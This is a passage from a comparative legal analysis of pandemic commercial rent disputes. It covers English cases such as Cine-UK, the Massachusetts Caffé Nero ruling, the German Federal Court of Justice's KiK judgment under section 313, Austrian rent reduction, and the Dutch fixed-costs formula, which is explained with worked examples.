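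Commerz Real had negotiated with its tenant under the government's voluntary code on pandemic rents, whereas the landlords before Dagnall had simply demanded full payment. Cine-UK argued that this difference was a reason to refuse summary judgment. Dagnall disagreed, because the code did not change anyone's legal rights and provided that tenants should pay if they could. He asked counsel for all three tenants whether their clients were unable to pay, and none said so.

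### Insurance for rent that was still due

The tenants had a more appealing argument about insurance. They had paid through their leases for the landlords' policy, which covered loss of rent after an outbreak of a notifiable disease within 25 miles. In January 2021 the Supreme Court had interpreted almost identical wording in *FCA v Arch*, a test case on business interruption insurance. It held that a business could claim if at least one of the cases that prompted the government's action was within the radius. There had been cases within 25 miles of all three premises. The tenants said that the insurer should therefore pay the rent, and that the landlords were at fault if they had bought too little cover.

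However, the landlords had not lost any rent for the purposes of the insurance. It covered their own business of owning and letting property, and their tenants still owed them every quarter's payment. Irwin Mitchell's *On the eleventh day of Christmas* summarises the Court of Appeal's later ruling that the insurance applied where a tenant had no legal obligation to pay, but not where a tenant could not pay or chose not to.

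The disease cover expressly applied without damage to the building, but the lease suspended rent only if there was damage. A landlord whose lease suspended rent during a compulsory closure could have used the cover, because it would have lost the rent. These landlords did not need it as long as their tenants were liable and solvent. The tenants had helped to pay for pandemic cover that could not reduce their own rent. Even if they had won this argument, the cover would have lasted only three months from the start of a loss, and the 2019–20 policy limited it to £100,000 for each loss.

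Both courts replied that tenants could have insured themselves. The leases restricted tenants from insuring the property, but Dagnall held that they could still insure their trade. Carroll (2022), in *Bank of New York Mellon (International) v Cine-UK Limited*, reports the Court of Appeal's view that Cine-UK could have bought a policy covering pandemics but had not. This is a good reason not to rewrite the lease of one tenant that went without insurance, but it does not show that insurers would have sold the same cover to every cinema and shop in the country, when one pandemic could make them all claim at once.

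### The clause that the tenants wanted

The tenants argued that if the rent cesser clauses did not cover the closure, the courts should imply a wider term that did. Cine-UK repeated this argument in the Court of Appeal, which heard its case in June 2022 together with *London Trocadero v Picturehouse*, about a cinema in central London. The court dismissed both appeals on 27 July.

A court will imply a term if the contract would not work without it, or if the term is so obvious that it goes without saying. The Estates Gazette law report *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd v Cine-UK Ltd* explains why the tenants could satisfy neither test. The leases worked without the term, because a tenant could be liable for rent on a closed cinema without any contradiction. The term was not obvious either, because the landlord would have said no if asked at signing whether a closure like this would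 suspend the rent.

Even if both sides would have wanted to provide for a closure, the court could not imply a term without being sure what they would have agreed. They might have suspended the rent, halved it, postponed it or added the lost months to the end of the lease, and the court had no way of finding out which. An implied term must also be necessary, so the tenants could not succeed merely by showing that sharing the loss would be fair.

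The Trocadero tenant proposed a second implied term that depended on attendance levels, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2022). The court called it "completely unworkable". A court has to assess an implied term by the circumstances when the parties signed, and applying this one would have required disputed expert evidence. A written clause could have avoided the problem by specifying a number of customers or a percentage of normal takings. The tenant was asking the court to add this kind of detail, which parties usually have to negotiate.

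### Pausing a lease

Because frustration would permanently end a lease over a short closure, the tenants also argued for temporary frustration, which Dagnall called suspensory frustration. It would stop the obligation to pay rent during the closure and let the lease continue as before afterwards.

Temporary frustration has some merit as an idea. Courts would have less reason to limit frustration narrowly if it lasted only as long as the closure, and it would have given the tenants what they wanted. Dagnall nevertheless gave judgment for the landlords. Under Bingham LJ's propositions in *The Super Servant Two*, frustration ends the contract at once and automatically. Temporary frustration is hard to reconcile with this, because a lease that resumes when the cinema reopens never ended.

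Another problem with a pause is that frustration releases both parties. A true pause would presumably free the landlord from its obligations during the closure, including its obligation to let the tenant keep its seats and screens in the building. The tenants wanted to stay in possession without paying, which is really a rent adjustment that puts the whole cost of the closure on the landlord.

A court would also have to decide when the pause began and ended. The Bristol cinema had to close from late March until 4 July 2020. After that it could open for limited numbers, but Cine-UK decided this was not worth doing, partly because the government's furlough scheme would help pay staff only if they did not work. The rules later closed the cinema again, allowed it in theory to open on a restricted basis from 18 November, and shut it once more in early December.

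It is not clear whether a pause should have covered August 2020, when the cinema could open legally but would probably have lost money. If the pause applied only while opening was illegal, Cine-UK would have owed full rent for a month with no takings. If it also applied while opening was uneconomic, the court would be protecting the tenant from poor trading, a risk that English law leaves with the tenant. A lease could settle this in advance by defining a closure, but a judge applying the doctrine of frustration has no such definition to use.

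The tenants also relied on illegality. The regulations made it an offence to open a cinema or bingo hall to the public, but the tenants could still lawfully hold their leases and pay their rent, and some staff could still go in. Under the rule that Marcus Smith J drew from *Schlesinger*, the illegality was not enough, because a closure of some months did not come close to removing substantially all of the benefit of a 35-year lease.

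The tenants could have answered that a court should compare each quarter's rent with what the tenant received in that quarter, not the closure with the whole lease. In April 2020 the cinema was of almost no use to Cine-UK, yet April's rent was due in full. The tenant lost very little when the closure is measured against the whole lease, but nearly everything it was paying for when the measure is a single quarter. Much of the disagreement in the rent cases is about which comparison to make, and the tenants' last defence tried to make the quarterly one.

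### What the rent paid for

That defence was failure of consideration, which courts now often call failure of basis. It belongs to the law of unjust enrichment, under which people must return benefits they have no right to keep. If two people understand that a payment depends on a condition and the condition fails, the recipient must return the money. Dagnall listed a temporary failure of consideration among the defences in 2021, although Falcon Chambers says nobody had argued the point before him in the form it took on appeal.

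On appeal, neither cinema tenant argued that frustration had ended its lease, and the grounds that Carroll lists do not include temporary frustration. The remaining issues were Cine-UK's rent cesser clause, the implied terms and failure of basis. The Court of Appeal therefore did not need to rule on temporary frustration, and Dagnall's decision on it remained that of a single master on a summary application.

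The failure of basis had to be total, but the tenants had lost the use of their cinemas for only part of a 35-year term, so they tried to divide the lease by time. They argued that the basis for the rent had failed completely for each period of closure, because both sides had assumed that the premises could lawfully be used as a cinema. They accepted that this was not a direct defence to a claim for rent, but argued that they would be entitled to get the rent back if they paid it, and could set that entitlement off against what they owed.

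Sir Julian Flaux, who gave the main judgment, rejected the argument at the first stage. He held that the tenants owed rent in return for a 35-year grant of the premises with exclusive possession. Their barrister accepted that this basis had not failed, but argued that lawful use as a cinema was a second basis, citing the clause that restricted how the tenants could use the premises. Flaux replied that the leases already stated when rent would stop. Adding another condition through unjust enrichment would change the bargain, and the leases had no gap for it to fill.

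The tenants' barrister did not rely on any understanding outside the lease. Flaux thought such an argument would have been hopeless because, as Marcus Smith J had explained in the *EMA* case, the landlord and the tenant want different things once one looks beyond the terms of a lease.

Robin Vos, the deputy judge who first decided the Trocadero case in 2021, had made a similar distinction. In his view, the tenant had expected to run a cinema without interruption, but people sign most contracts with expectations that may be disappointed, and the contract determines who bears that risk. But he thought it arguable that a court could divide the rent by time if the basis had failed. The Court of Appeal declined to decide this question, which it called potentially complex.

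Falcon Chambers argues that rent cannot be divided in this way, because the tenant receives its whole estate on the first day and the rent, although paid in instalments, is the price of the whole. Its writers had acted for a landlord, but they cite two High Court decisions in which the judges refused to hold that the consideration for rent payable in advance had failed merely because the lease ended before the rent period did. But the Supreme Court had said in *Barnes v Eastenders* that courts will divide a payment where this reflects commercial reality, and many tenants would probably say that each quarter's rent pays for that quarter. The question remains open in English law, though it would matter only if a tenant could first show that its rent depended on lawful use.

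The Court of Appeal's account of the rent is in some tension with Lord Simon's remark that the tenant in *Panalpina* had bargained for the use of a warehouse, but the two can be reconciled. Lord Simon was explaining why a lease could in principle become so useless that it should end. Flaux was dealing with leases that everybody accepted were still in force, so their terms decided who paid.

Dagnall's treatment of the permitted use is less satisfying. According to Carroll, the court held that a lease allowing only a cinema did not change who bore the risk, and noted that Cine-UK could ask its landlord for permission to use the building differently. Under the clause quoted in the judgment, Cine-UK could change to most other leisure uses after the first five years, or to any other use with the landlord's consent, which the landlord could not unreasonably withhold. This would help if people stopped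 going to the cinema, but the regulations of March 2020 also closed theatres, concert halls, bingo halls, gyms and indoor leisure centres, so the right to switch to another leisure use was nearly worthless when Cine-UK needed it.

A right to sublet or change the use of the premises protects a tenant less when the same event also closes most of the alternatives. The EMA could hope to sublet because Brexit had not stopped other businesses from using offices, but in the spring of 2020 a cinema would have had trouble finding another leisure operator that could open. The decision may still have been right, because Cine-UK had agreed to pay rent for 35 years and had obtained no promise that any particular use would remain lawful.

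Forsters' *Court of Appeal decision in COVID-19 rent arrears case* (2022) noted that tenants' remaining route after the appeal was arbitration under a 2022 Act.

### Three months without rent in Boston

American courts use a related doctrine called frustration of purpose, which developed from *Krell v. Henry*. Tenants generally did badly there too. Hunton's *Massachusetts Court* reported in early 2021 that courts had largely rejected tenants' common-law defences. Holland & Knight (2021) described decisions that varied with the facts and the law of each jurisdiction.

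The best-known success for a tenant was *UMNV 205–207 Newbury v. Caffé Nero*, which the Massachusetts Superior Court decided in February 2021. As Nakamura explains in *UMNV 205-207 Newbury, LLC v. Caffé Nero Americas, Inc*, the coffee chain had a 15-year lease from 2017 on premises in Boston that it could use only for a sit-down café. In March 2020 the state's governor banned on-premises eating and drinking at restaurants and cafés. Caffé Nero stopped paying rent, and the landlord sued.

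Judge Kenneth Salinger held that Caffé Nero's obligation to pay rent was "discharged while it was barred from letting customers ...", in a passage quoted on the legal site JD Supra. That period ran at least from 24 March to 22 June 2020, so Caffé Nero had not broken its lease by withholding the rent for it. Although the judge used the word "discharged", the lease continued, and rent was due again once customers could return. In substance, he gave Caffé Nero the temporary relief that Dagnall refused to the three English tenants two months later.

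Three months is one-sixtieth of a 15-year term, or less than 2%. This is a tenth of the proportion that was too small to end the lease in *Panalpina*, and smaller than any of the proportions in the table. The café would have lost under the English tests. Salinger was not being asked to end the lease, so the closure did not need to take up a large part of it. He could compare three months' rent with what the café could do in those months, when it could not do the one thing its lease allowed.

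Lawyers at the time were unsure how unusual the ruling was. Mayer Brown, in *COVID-19 and Frustration of Purpose* (2021), knew of no earlier pandemic case in which a court had excused rent on this ground, whereas K&L Gates, in *COVID-19 Continues to Leave Commercial Landlords and Tenants Frustrated* (2021), called the Massachusetts court "the latest" to do so. Hunton described the circumstances as narrow. The Superior Court is a trial court, so its ruling did not bind judges elsewhere or settle the law in Massachusetts. Many tenants did not need a ruling because their landlords had agreed to reduce or postpone the rent temporarily to keep them, as Nixon Peabody noted in *Ground Nero for retail and restaurant landlords* (2021).

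Other American courts reached different results over similar closures. In *Gap v. Ponte Gadea* (2021), a federal judge in New York rejected the clothing retailer's claim of frustration and held it to its rent. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), a bankruptcy court in Illinois ruled partly for the tenant, but on the wording of the lease. The lease excused either party from performing while government orders hindered its performance. The Illinois order closed the restaurant's dining room but allowed takeaway. The kitchen took up about a quarter of the floor space, so the court held that the restaurant still owed at least a quarter of its rent.

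### Exchanging the leases

These results differ partly because the leases differed and partly because the law did. One way to separate the two causes is to consider how another court would have ruled on each lease.

If Caffé Nero's lease had been for a café in London, its strongest argument would have been that the lease allowed only a sit-down café. But the Court of Appeal held that a restriction to one use leaves the risk of closure with the tenant. Without a clause suspending the rent, Caffé Nero would have had to pay for all three months. The result in Boston was therefore different because the legal doctrine was different.

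Cine-UK would have had a reasonable argument before Judge Salinger for the period from late March to early July 2020. The landlord could have argued that the Bristol lease allowed a wider range of uses, and Cine-UK could have answered that most of them were illegal at the time. August would have been harder, because the reasoning in *Caffé Nero* depends on the tenant being barred from letting customers in, and by then the cinema could open but had decided not to.

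The restaurant in *Hitz* owed only part of its rent because its lease excused performance during government orders. An English court could also have enforced that clause, since parties can agree in advance how a closure will affect the rent. The restaurant might still have lost, because a landlord could argue that a ban on diners does not hinder anyone from making a bank transfer, and that the restaurant was merely short of money. But that dispute would be about the meaning of the clause, so an English judge could accept the tenant's reading without recognising temporary frustration.

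None of the general doctrines in these cases divided the cost of a closure between landlord and tenant. The English tenants owed all their rent, and Caffé Nero owed none for the three months when it could not seat customers. The restaurant in Illinois paid in proportion to the floor space it could use, but the court could divide the rent this way only because of a clause in the lease.

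## Germany's statutory presumption and the Federal Court of Justice

In Germany a judge can reduce the rent even if the lease has no clause like the Illinois restaurant's, because section 313 of the Civil Code lets a court change a contract's terms when its underlying circumstances have changed. German judges disagreed about how to use this power during the pandemic. For one shop's rent for April 2020, a court in Chemnitz awarded the landlord €7,854.00 and a court in Dresden awarded €3,720.09. In January 2022 the Federal Court of Justice held that the Dresden court could consider a reduction but should not have halved the rent without finding out what the shop had lost.

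### What section 313 requires

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil XII ZR 8/21* (2022), the judgment in that case, defines the basis of a contract as the assumptions about present or future circumstances that both sides shared at signing and on which they built their agreement. One side's assumption can also count if the other side could recognise it and did not object. This is wider than the common purpose that Marcus Smith J looked for in the EMA's lease, because a landlord who noticed the tenant's assumption and did not object may have to accept it as part of the basis.

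Section 313 has three elements:

1. The circumstances that formed the basis of the contract changed seriously after the parties signed it.
2. If the parties had foreseen the change, they would have made a different contract or none.
3. Considering all the circumstances, and especially how the contract or the law allocates risk, it would be unreasonable to hold one party to the unchanged contract.

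A party that establishes all three elements can demand an adjustment, but only as far as the third requires. A tenant can therefore ask for a lower rent for one month and keep its lease.

The third element is the hardest to satisfy. Holding the party to the contract must produce an intolerable result. A party that accepted a risk usually cannot rely on section 313 when that risk occurs. A commercial tenant ordinarily bears the risk of making no profit from the premises, even if a new law or an official order damages the business. Schmidt (2022), in *Risikotragung bei Großkatastrophen*, an article on contracts and large-scale disasters, stresses that section 313 is not a "pity clause", a phrase he takes from another scholar. In his view, the section completes the more specific rules on defects and impossibility and must follow the same allocation of risk.

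### A presumption about the first element

Courts had mostly rejected this argument by the time the legislature stepped in, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Interference with the Basis of the Transaction Due to the Covid-19 Pandemic*. In November 2020 the justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, announced a clarification that pandemic restrictions would "regularly" amount to a disturbance of the basis of a lease, according to a parliamentary paper of the Deutscher Bundestag (2021). The result was Article 240 section 7 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code (EGBGB), in force from 31 December 2020.

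White & Case's *Gewerberaummiete* (2021) quotes the main provision, which applies when state measures against COVID-19 leave non-residential premises unusable for the tenant's business, or usable only with considerable restrictions. The law then presumes that a circumstance forming the basis of the lease has changed seriously since the parties signed it. A second subsection, which IWW reproduces, extends the presumption to the *Pacht*, a lease that also entitles the tenant to the income from the property.

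Article 240 section 7 presumes only the serious change, the first of the three elements. It does not presume that the parties would have agreed on something else, that full rent is unreasonable, or that the rent must fall. It also does not specify what form an adjustment should take. If the florist in the imagined street of ten shops were in Germany, she would not have to prove that the closure had seriously changed the basis of her lease. But if she had sold as many flowers as usual by telephone and also received a grant, she could still owe the full rent.

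Some scholars thought the provision achieved almost nothing. Schmidt cites two who called it a legislative grab at thin air and another who called it a fairly pointless presumption, though one he cites had a better opinion of it. The Bundesgerichtshof partly supported the critics, describing the provision's content as narrow and saying that a disruption on the scale of the pandemic satisfied the first element anyway. The presumption therefore spared tenants from proving the element they could already prove most easily.

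The explanatory material published with the bill may have helped tenants more than the provision did. Its premise was that, unless the lease provided otherwise, the burdens of state measures against the pandemic usually fell within neither the landlord's nor the tenant's sphere of risk. The court cited this premise, which concerns the third element, when it held that a closure went beyond a tenant's ordinary risk.

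The provision came into force eight months after the Chemnitz shop had reopened. According to the explanatory material, it applied to past events, but one commentator considered this impermissibly retroactive. The court did not decide the question because it would have found a serious change even without the presumption. Schmidt cites the same paragraphs of the judgment for the view that the provision has no retroactive effect, but they do not decide the point. Since the provision covers only measures against COVID-19, a tenant affected by another emergency would have to rely on section 313 alone.

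### Thirty-two days in a textile shop

DLA Piper (2022) identifies the tenant as KiK, a clothing retailer. In September 2013, it leased a building and parking spaces in Saxony for a shop selling textiles and everyday goods. The monthly rent was €7,854 plus running costs. Saxony ordered most shops to close, and this one was closed from 19 March to 19 April 2020.

KiK had paid the rent for March but not for April. It argued that it owed no rent for the days when it had to close, and had therefore overpaid €3,293.61 for the last thirteen days of March. It set this off against the €2,879.80 that, on this reasoning, it owed for the eleven days of April after reopening, and claimed to owe nothing more.

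The Chemnitz court ordered KiK to pay all of April's rent. On 24 February 2021 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden instead halved the rent for each day of closure.

| | March 2020 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent under the lease | €7,854.00 | €7,854.00 |
| Days closed | 13 of 31 | 19 of 30 |
| Half the rent for those days | €1,646.81 | €2,487.10 |
| Rent due after the reduction | €6,207.19 | €5,366.90 |

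Because KiK had paid March in full, it had overpaid by €1,646.81. Setting this off against the €5,366.90 due for April left €3,720.09.

The Dresden judges halved the rent because neither party had caused or foreseen the disruption. They left open whether state aid would have changed the amount, since they could not establish that either side had received any. They also noted that the shop, unlike a restaurant, could not keep trading through takeaway or collection.

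Other German courts had divided losses equally before. In one case Schmidt describes, a trip to Prague was cancelled after the Chernobyl accident, and the Bundesgerichtshof let the organiser charge the traveller half of the hotel's cancellation costs. In another, a German brewery had agreed to supply beer to an Iranian importer as compensation for an earlier defective delivery, but the 1979 revolution brought a ban on alcohol. The brewery had to pay the importer half the profit he would have made.

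Schmidt considers both decisions poorly reasoned because each made one party pay without receiving anything in return. He prefers a decision by the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe, which held that musicians hired for a carnival party were owed no fee after the party lost its hall because of the Gulf War. The Dresden court had cited this case in support of its own result, and Schmidt calls that citation misleading.

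Like the Dresden court that halved pandemic rent, courts in Berlin and Cologne favoured an equal split, though the Cologne case concerned a hotel booking. *Gewerberaummiete während der Corona-Pandemie* (2021), a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern, halved a shop's rent while it had to stay closed but required full rent after it reopened under restrictions. The reduction therefore had a clear end date, much like the date in the *Caffé Nero* case.

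Allen & Overy's *Second judgment by a German Higher Regional Court on rental payments* reported that the Karlsruhe court decided another KiK case on the same day as the Dresden court and reached a different result. The Munich court also rejected a flat reduction and, according to Sonntag & Partner (2022), required judges to assess all the circumstances of each case. KiK's rent for a closed shop could therefore depend on the shop's region.

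### No defect, and nothing impossible

Before turning to section 313, the Bundesgerichtshof considered two other rules that could have lowered KiK's rent without an inquiry into hardship. A law of March 2020 restricted landlords' right to terminate leases for pandemic arrears, but the court held that this law did not displace the ordinary rules.

Under section 536 of the Civil Code, rent falls if the premises have a defect. A legal restriction on using them can be a defect, but only if it arises from the condition, nature or location of the particular premises. Saxony closed shops because customers gathered in them. The order applied throughout the state, whatever the building or street was like, so it did not make KiK's premises defective. It did not stop KiK from using the rooms in other ways or the landlord from providing them.

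KiK replied that customers could not reach the shop and that the lease specified retail use. The court accepted that blocked access can be a defect, for example when nearby public building works make it hard to get in, but this closure was unrelated to the site. It also held that an honest tenant would not understand a landlord's agreement to retail use as a guarantee of that use in all conceivable circumstances. English judges reached a similar conclusion about Cine-UK's lease.

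Cases from the First World War gave KiK better support. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, had treated a police ban on dancing as a defect in a tavern leased mainly for dances. Schmidt describes a second wartime case, about a shop on the North Sea island of Borkum. A bathing ban kept summer visitors away, and the tenant did not have to pay, even though the ban did not apply to the shop.

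The Bundesgerichtshof refused to follow the dance cases because they rested on an older, wider idea of a defect. Judges decided those cases before the doctrine of the basis of the contract was available to them. Schmidt traces that doctrine to a 1921 book by Oertmann. Schmidt accepts that courts now define a defect more narrowly, but argues that the old cases allocated the risk correctly and that their results should stand under section 313.

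Under the second rule, which concerns impossibility, one party does not have to pay if the other cannot perform. The rule did not apply to KiK's lease because the landlord could still provide the shop. A later decision about a hotel shows the rule's importance more clearly. Peter Günter, one of the judges in both cases, described that decision in a lecture (Günter 2025, in *Aktuelle Rechtsprechung des Bundesgerichtshofs zum Gewerberaummietrecht*, gives the facts in detail).

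A coach company had booked hotel rooms in Lower Saxony for two group tours in March 2020 and paid €8,426.40 in advance. On 18 March the district banned hotels from accommodating tourists. In January 2024 the court held that the company was entitled to its money back because the hotel could not legally provide what it had promised. The court treated the temporary ban as a permanent obstacle because the company had booked for particular dates and nobody could say in mid-March how long the restrictions would last. It rejected the hotel's request for an adjustment under section 313 because the rules on impossibility had already released both sides, leaving no obligations to adjust.

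Under these two cases, the outcome depends heavily on whom the authorities restricted. The ban on accommodation stopped the hotel from performing, so the coach company recovered everything. If the district had instead banned coach tours and left hotels open, the rooms would have been just as empty, but the company would in principle have borne the risk of not being able to use them and would have needed section 313 to avoid paying.

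Schmidt uses a similar comparison against the equal split. In May 2022 the Bundesgerichtshof held that a gym had to refund all the fees members had paid for a period of compulsory closure. He points out that the gym's owner was as much a victim of the pandemic as a shopkeeper. Anyone who thinks a landlord and a shop should share the loss equally because of the pandemic has to explain why a gym and its members should not do the same.

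### The general basis

The Bundesgerichtshof held that the closure had disturbed the "general basis" of KiK's lease, German lawyers' term for the expectation that revolution, war, expulsion, hyperinflation or a catastrophe will not overturn the political, economic and social framework of a contract. Neither party had imagined in 2013 that a pandemic would lead the authorities to close the shop. This satisfied the first element of section 313.

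On the second element, the court thought that honest parties who had foreseen the closure would have provided some way to adjust the rent rather than place the whole economic risk on the tenant. The English Court of Appeal, by contrast, had assumed that Cine-UK's landlord would have refused such a term if the tenant had asked for it.

The two courts were answering different legal questions. An English judge cannot imply a term without knowing what it would have been, whereas a German judge needs to find only that the parties would have agreed on something different, and can work out the adjustment later. The German test is easier for the tenant to meet, but it relies on honest parties imagined by the court. KiK's actual landlord might well have insisted on full rent. Schmidt raises this possibility and notes that some landlords had enough bargaining power to make a tenant accept almost anything,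 and that others may have charged a lower rent in return for taking no risk.

KiK's landlord also pointed to a clause in the lease that denied the tenant any rent reduction or damages if the gas, electricity or water failed through no fault of the landlord, or if there were floods "or other catastrophes". A pandemic is arguably a catastrophe, but the court held that the clause covered only claims for defects and damages. The court narrowly interprets terms that change the usual allocation of risk. KiK's landlord lost this point because it had not negotiated a term that clearly made the tenant pay during a pandemic. In the English cases, it was the tenants who needed a special term, and they lost because their leases did not provide for a closure without physical damage.

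The Dresden judges had derived almost all their other conclusions from the disturbance of the general basis. They reasoned that because the crisis affected the whole system, neither party should bear the risk alone, full rent was unreasonable and each side should bear half. The Bundesgerichtshof agreed that a compulsory closure went beyond the ordinary risk of trading and that neither side usually bears such a risk alone. But this did not entitle every closed shop to a rent reduction, let alone to the same reduction.

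Schmidt doubts that a disaster's scale should alter the allocation of risk. He asks why it should matter to two parties whether an event affects only their contract or hundreds of thousands of others too. But the court also relied on the facts that neither party was responsible for the closure and that the measures were not aimed at anything particular to the business or the building.

### What a judge must weigh

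The decisive error in Dresden concerned the third element. The statute requires a judge to consider all the circumstances of the individual case, so the court could not replace that inquiry with a fixed fraction. Paragraphs 58 to 60 set out what to weigh:

- **The shop's lost turnover.** The judge looks at the premises in question during the closure. A retail chain's total turnover is irrelevant, so profits from its other branches do not count against it.
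- **Steps to limit the loss.** What the tenant did counts, and so does what it could have done.
- **State aid.** Grants count, because otherwise a tenant could receive more than it had lost. Loans do not, because the tenant has to repay them.
- **Insurance.** A payment from the tenant's business insurance can count in the same way as a grant.
- **The landlord's position.** The judge must also consider the landlord's interests, though the judgment does not say which ones or how much they weigh.

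The insurance factor probably helped few landlords. Two weeks later, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Versicherungsschutz in einer Betriebsschließungsversicherung* (2022) held that one set of standard insurance terms covered only certain kinds of closure. Schmidt notes that courts denied cover to many policyholders because their policies did not extend to COVID-19.

The tenant does not have to show that the closure threatened its survival. This helped tenants because, according to FGvW, the courts in Karlsruhe and Munich had allowed adjustments only in exceptional cases where the tenant's existence was in danger. Under that test, a large chain like KiK could hardly ever have obtained a reduction for a single shop.

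The tenant, however, bears most of the burden of proof. It must prove its losses and its reasonable efforts to offset them. If it says it received no state aid, it must show that it applied without success, or the court will treat it as if it had received the money. The landlord must prove any claim that something other than the pandemic caused the losses. This division is sensible because the tenant has the accounts and knows which grants it applied for. But a shopkeeper who missed an application deadline in the confusion of 2020 may lose both the grant and the rent reduction.

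The Dresden court had made few of these findings. It should have decided whether KiK had received aid, which the parties disputed. The Bundesgerichtshof added that KiK had paid its rent in full for the rest of 2020, so the Dresden court should have asked whether the loss of turnover had been serious enough to make April's rent unreasonable.

That last point is weaker than the others. A tenant may pay later rent because it has reopened or wants to keep its landlord's goodwill, and neither reason shows how much the shop lost in April. If judges give much weight to later payment, they come close to asking whether the tenant could afford the rent, although the court had just held that a tenant need not show a threat to its survival.

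The judgment also does not explain how to turn the five factors into an amount of rent. Suppose that a shop with a monthly rent of €8,000 lost 80% of its usual takings and received a grant of €3,000. The lost takings favour a reduction and the grant weighs against one, but a judge could not tell from them whether the rent should be €7,000 or €4,000. A procedural rule allows judges to estimate, so two careful judges could reach different figures without either making a legal error. The Bundesgerichtshof set the Dresden judgment aside and sent the case back for a new hearing without suggesting a figure.

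Adjusting a contract does not always mean lowering the price. Schmidt discusses another 2022 decision, about a couple who had hired rooms for a wedding party that a public ban prevented. A lower court had awarded them half their money back. The Bundesgerichtshof held that they owed the full price because they had refused to move the party to another date. A wedding party can be held later with little loss to either side, but KiK could not make up later for the trading it lost in April.

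### Half the rent is seldom half the loss

Splitting the rent equally is attractive because neither side caused the closure. Schmidt quotes two defenders of this approach, Finkenauer and Stahl, who could see no other standard for a danger that threatened everybody. He replies that they consider only the rent and ignore what the tenant lost by not trading.

Suppose a shop pays €8,000 a month in rent and expects to earn €13,000 a month before rent, leaving a profit of €5,000. It has to close for a month and earns nothing. If we ignore state aid and any sales the shop makes up later, the closure causes a loss of €13,000, and the rent still owed for that month determines how the landlord and tenant share it.

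| Rent paid for the month | Tenant's loss compared with a normal month | Landlord's loss |
|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | €13,000 | €0 |
| €4,000 | €9,000 | €4,000 |
| €0 | €5,000 | €8,000 |

If the tenant pays half the rent, it loses more than twice as much as the landlord. For each to lose €6,500, the tenant would have to pay €1,500. In general, if the shop expects to earn M before paying a rent of R, the two share the loss equally when the tenant pays R − M/2. This is half the rent only when M equals R, so that the shop would have earned just enough to cover its rent. If M is more than twice R, the landlord would have to pay the tenant.

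Schmidt says that treating the parties as a community sharing a danger would lead to landlords paying their tenants' lost profits, which few people would want. He says it would also turn contract law into a way of spreading public burdens. He prefers to leave each side with its own kind of loss. When the landlord has tied its rent to a particular use and that use becomes wholly impossible, the landlord loses the rent and the tenant loses the trade, so in his view reducing the rent to zero already shares the consequences.

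He does not apply this to every tenant. If a lease allows any commercial use, a hairdresser who has to close could in theory use the room as an office or a store, so she bears the risk of her choice of business. But he would usually presume that the landlord shared the risk if the landlord knew the intended use and the rent reflected the expected takings. His test is what a new tenant would have paid for the same use during the lockdown. This would have been hard to apply in April 2020, when few people were renting shops. It also requires a judge to value partial use, since even a closed amusement arcade, he notes, remained a safe place to store the machines.

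Austrian law comes closer to his position. ÖVI's *Zweite OGH Entscheidung zum Mietzinsminderungsanspruch während des Betretungsverbots* reports that the Supreme Court released a nail studio and beauty salon in a shopping centre from all rent while a ban kept customers out. If a tenant can still partly use the premises, the rent falls in proportion to the lost use. For a business that cannot open at all, this rule is as easy to apply as Dresden's and requires no information about grants or profits.

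The equal split is still predictable and easy to apply, since a landlord and tenant need only the lease and the dates of closure, and no lawyer. Its main fault is that it gives the same reduction to tenants in very different positions. Suppose two neighbouring shops each owe €4,000 in rent, and one receives a grant of €3,600 towards it. Under the equal split, that shop pays €2,000 and keeps €1,600 of the grant, while the other pays €2,000 out of its savings. A court that weighs each case individually can refuse the first shop a reduction and give the second a larger one.

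It can do so only after somebody has examined both shops' accounts, which takes time. KiK withheld its rent in April 2020. Twenty-one months later, after hearings in three courts, the parties still did not know how much of the €7,854.00 it owed. Oberlandesgericht Dresden's *Terminhinweis* (2021) announced an October 2021 hearing in a separate case, in which another landlord claimed four months' rent from a textile retailer across two lockdowns. When there are thousands of such disputes, more accurate judgments may help few tenants, because most cannot spend two years arguing over one month's rent.

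Most parties, however, did not need a judgment. The Deutscher Bundestag paper mentions a voluntary code between the retail and property associations, and a claim that many landlords had given larger reductions than the code recommended. Parties who bargain without a fixed fraction can take account of a grant or a good month of online orders. But they also have to guess what a court would award, and after January 2022 a landlord could fairly ask to see the accounts of a tenant who wanted the rent halved.

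The Bundesgerichtshof was right on the wording of section 313, which requires courts to consider each case individually. A court cannot apply a fixed fraction instead just because there are many cases. The legislature could have set one in December 2020 by presuming that a closed shop owed half its rent and allowing either party to prove that another figure was fairer. That rule would have been nearly as easy to apply as the Dresden court's when tenants accepted the half, and it would still have allowed a different result for a shop whose grant had covered its rent. A formula based on each tenant's lost turnover, like the one Dutch courts adopted, would have required more information but less discretion than Germany's case-by-case weighing.

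## Formulas, moratoria and arbitration for whole classes of leases

The Dutch formula came from a dispute over one building. A landlord had let it to the brewer Heineken, which sublet it to a partnership running a hospitality business there. The government closed such businesses from 15 March to 1 June 2020. Heineken owned about 130 such premises and rented some 600 more, so it faced the same problem at hundreds of sites. It waived its tenants' rent for April and May and asked its own landlords to waive one of those two months' rent. This landlord refused, Heineken withheld the money anyway, and the landlord sued.

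The local judge in Roermond put questions to the Supreme Court, under a procedure for points of law on which many other cases depend. Amiel and Moosa (2022), two lawyers, reprint and annotate the Supreme Court's decision of 24 December 2021 (ECLI:NL:HR:2021:1974). The judge had asked only about the closure of hospitality businesses, but the court's answer also covered shops and similar premises, and any pandemic measure, including official advice, that kept most customers away.

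Article 6:258 of the Dutch Civil Code, which resembles Germany's section 313, lets a judge change a contract, retroactively if necessary, when unforeseen circumstances make it unreasonable for one party to insist on the original terms. "Unforeseen" here means that the contract made no provision for a future event. The court presumed this of every lease signed before 15 March 2020, unless there was concrete evidence otherwise. Neither a clause ruling out rent reductions for defects nor a rent that rose with turnover rebutted the presumption.

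### The Dutch calculation

In paragraph 3.3.1 the court explained that it was supplying a model because so many cases raised the same problem. The model is known as the fixed-costs method. Bol (2022), in *Prejudiciële beslissing Hoge Raad*, traces it to a judgment that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had given three months earlier. It has four steps:

1. Express the agreed rent as a percentage of the tenant's total fixed costs.
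2. Take the same percentage of the tenant's TVL, a government grant towards fixed costs, and subtract it from the rent.
3. Compare turnover with a similar period before the pandemic to find the percentage fall.
4. Apply that percentage to the remaining rent and divide the result equally between landlord and tenant.

As a formula:

**Rent reduction = (agreed rent − grant attributed to rent) × percentage fall in turnover × 50%**

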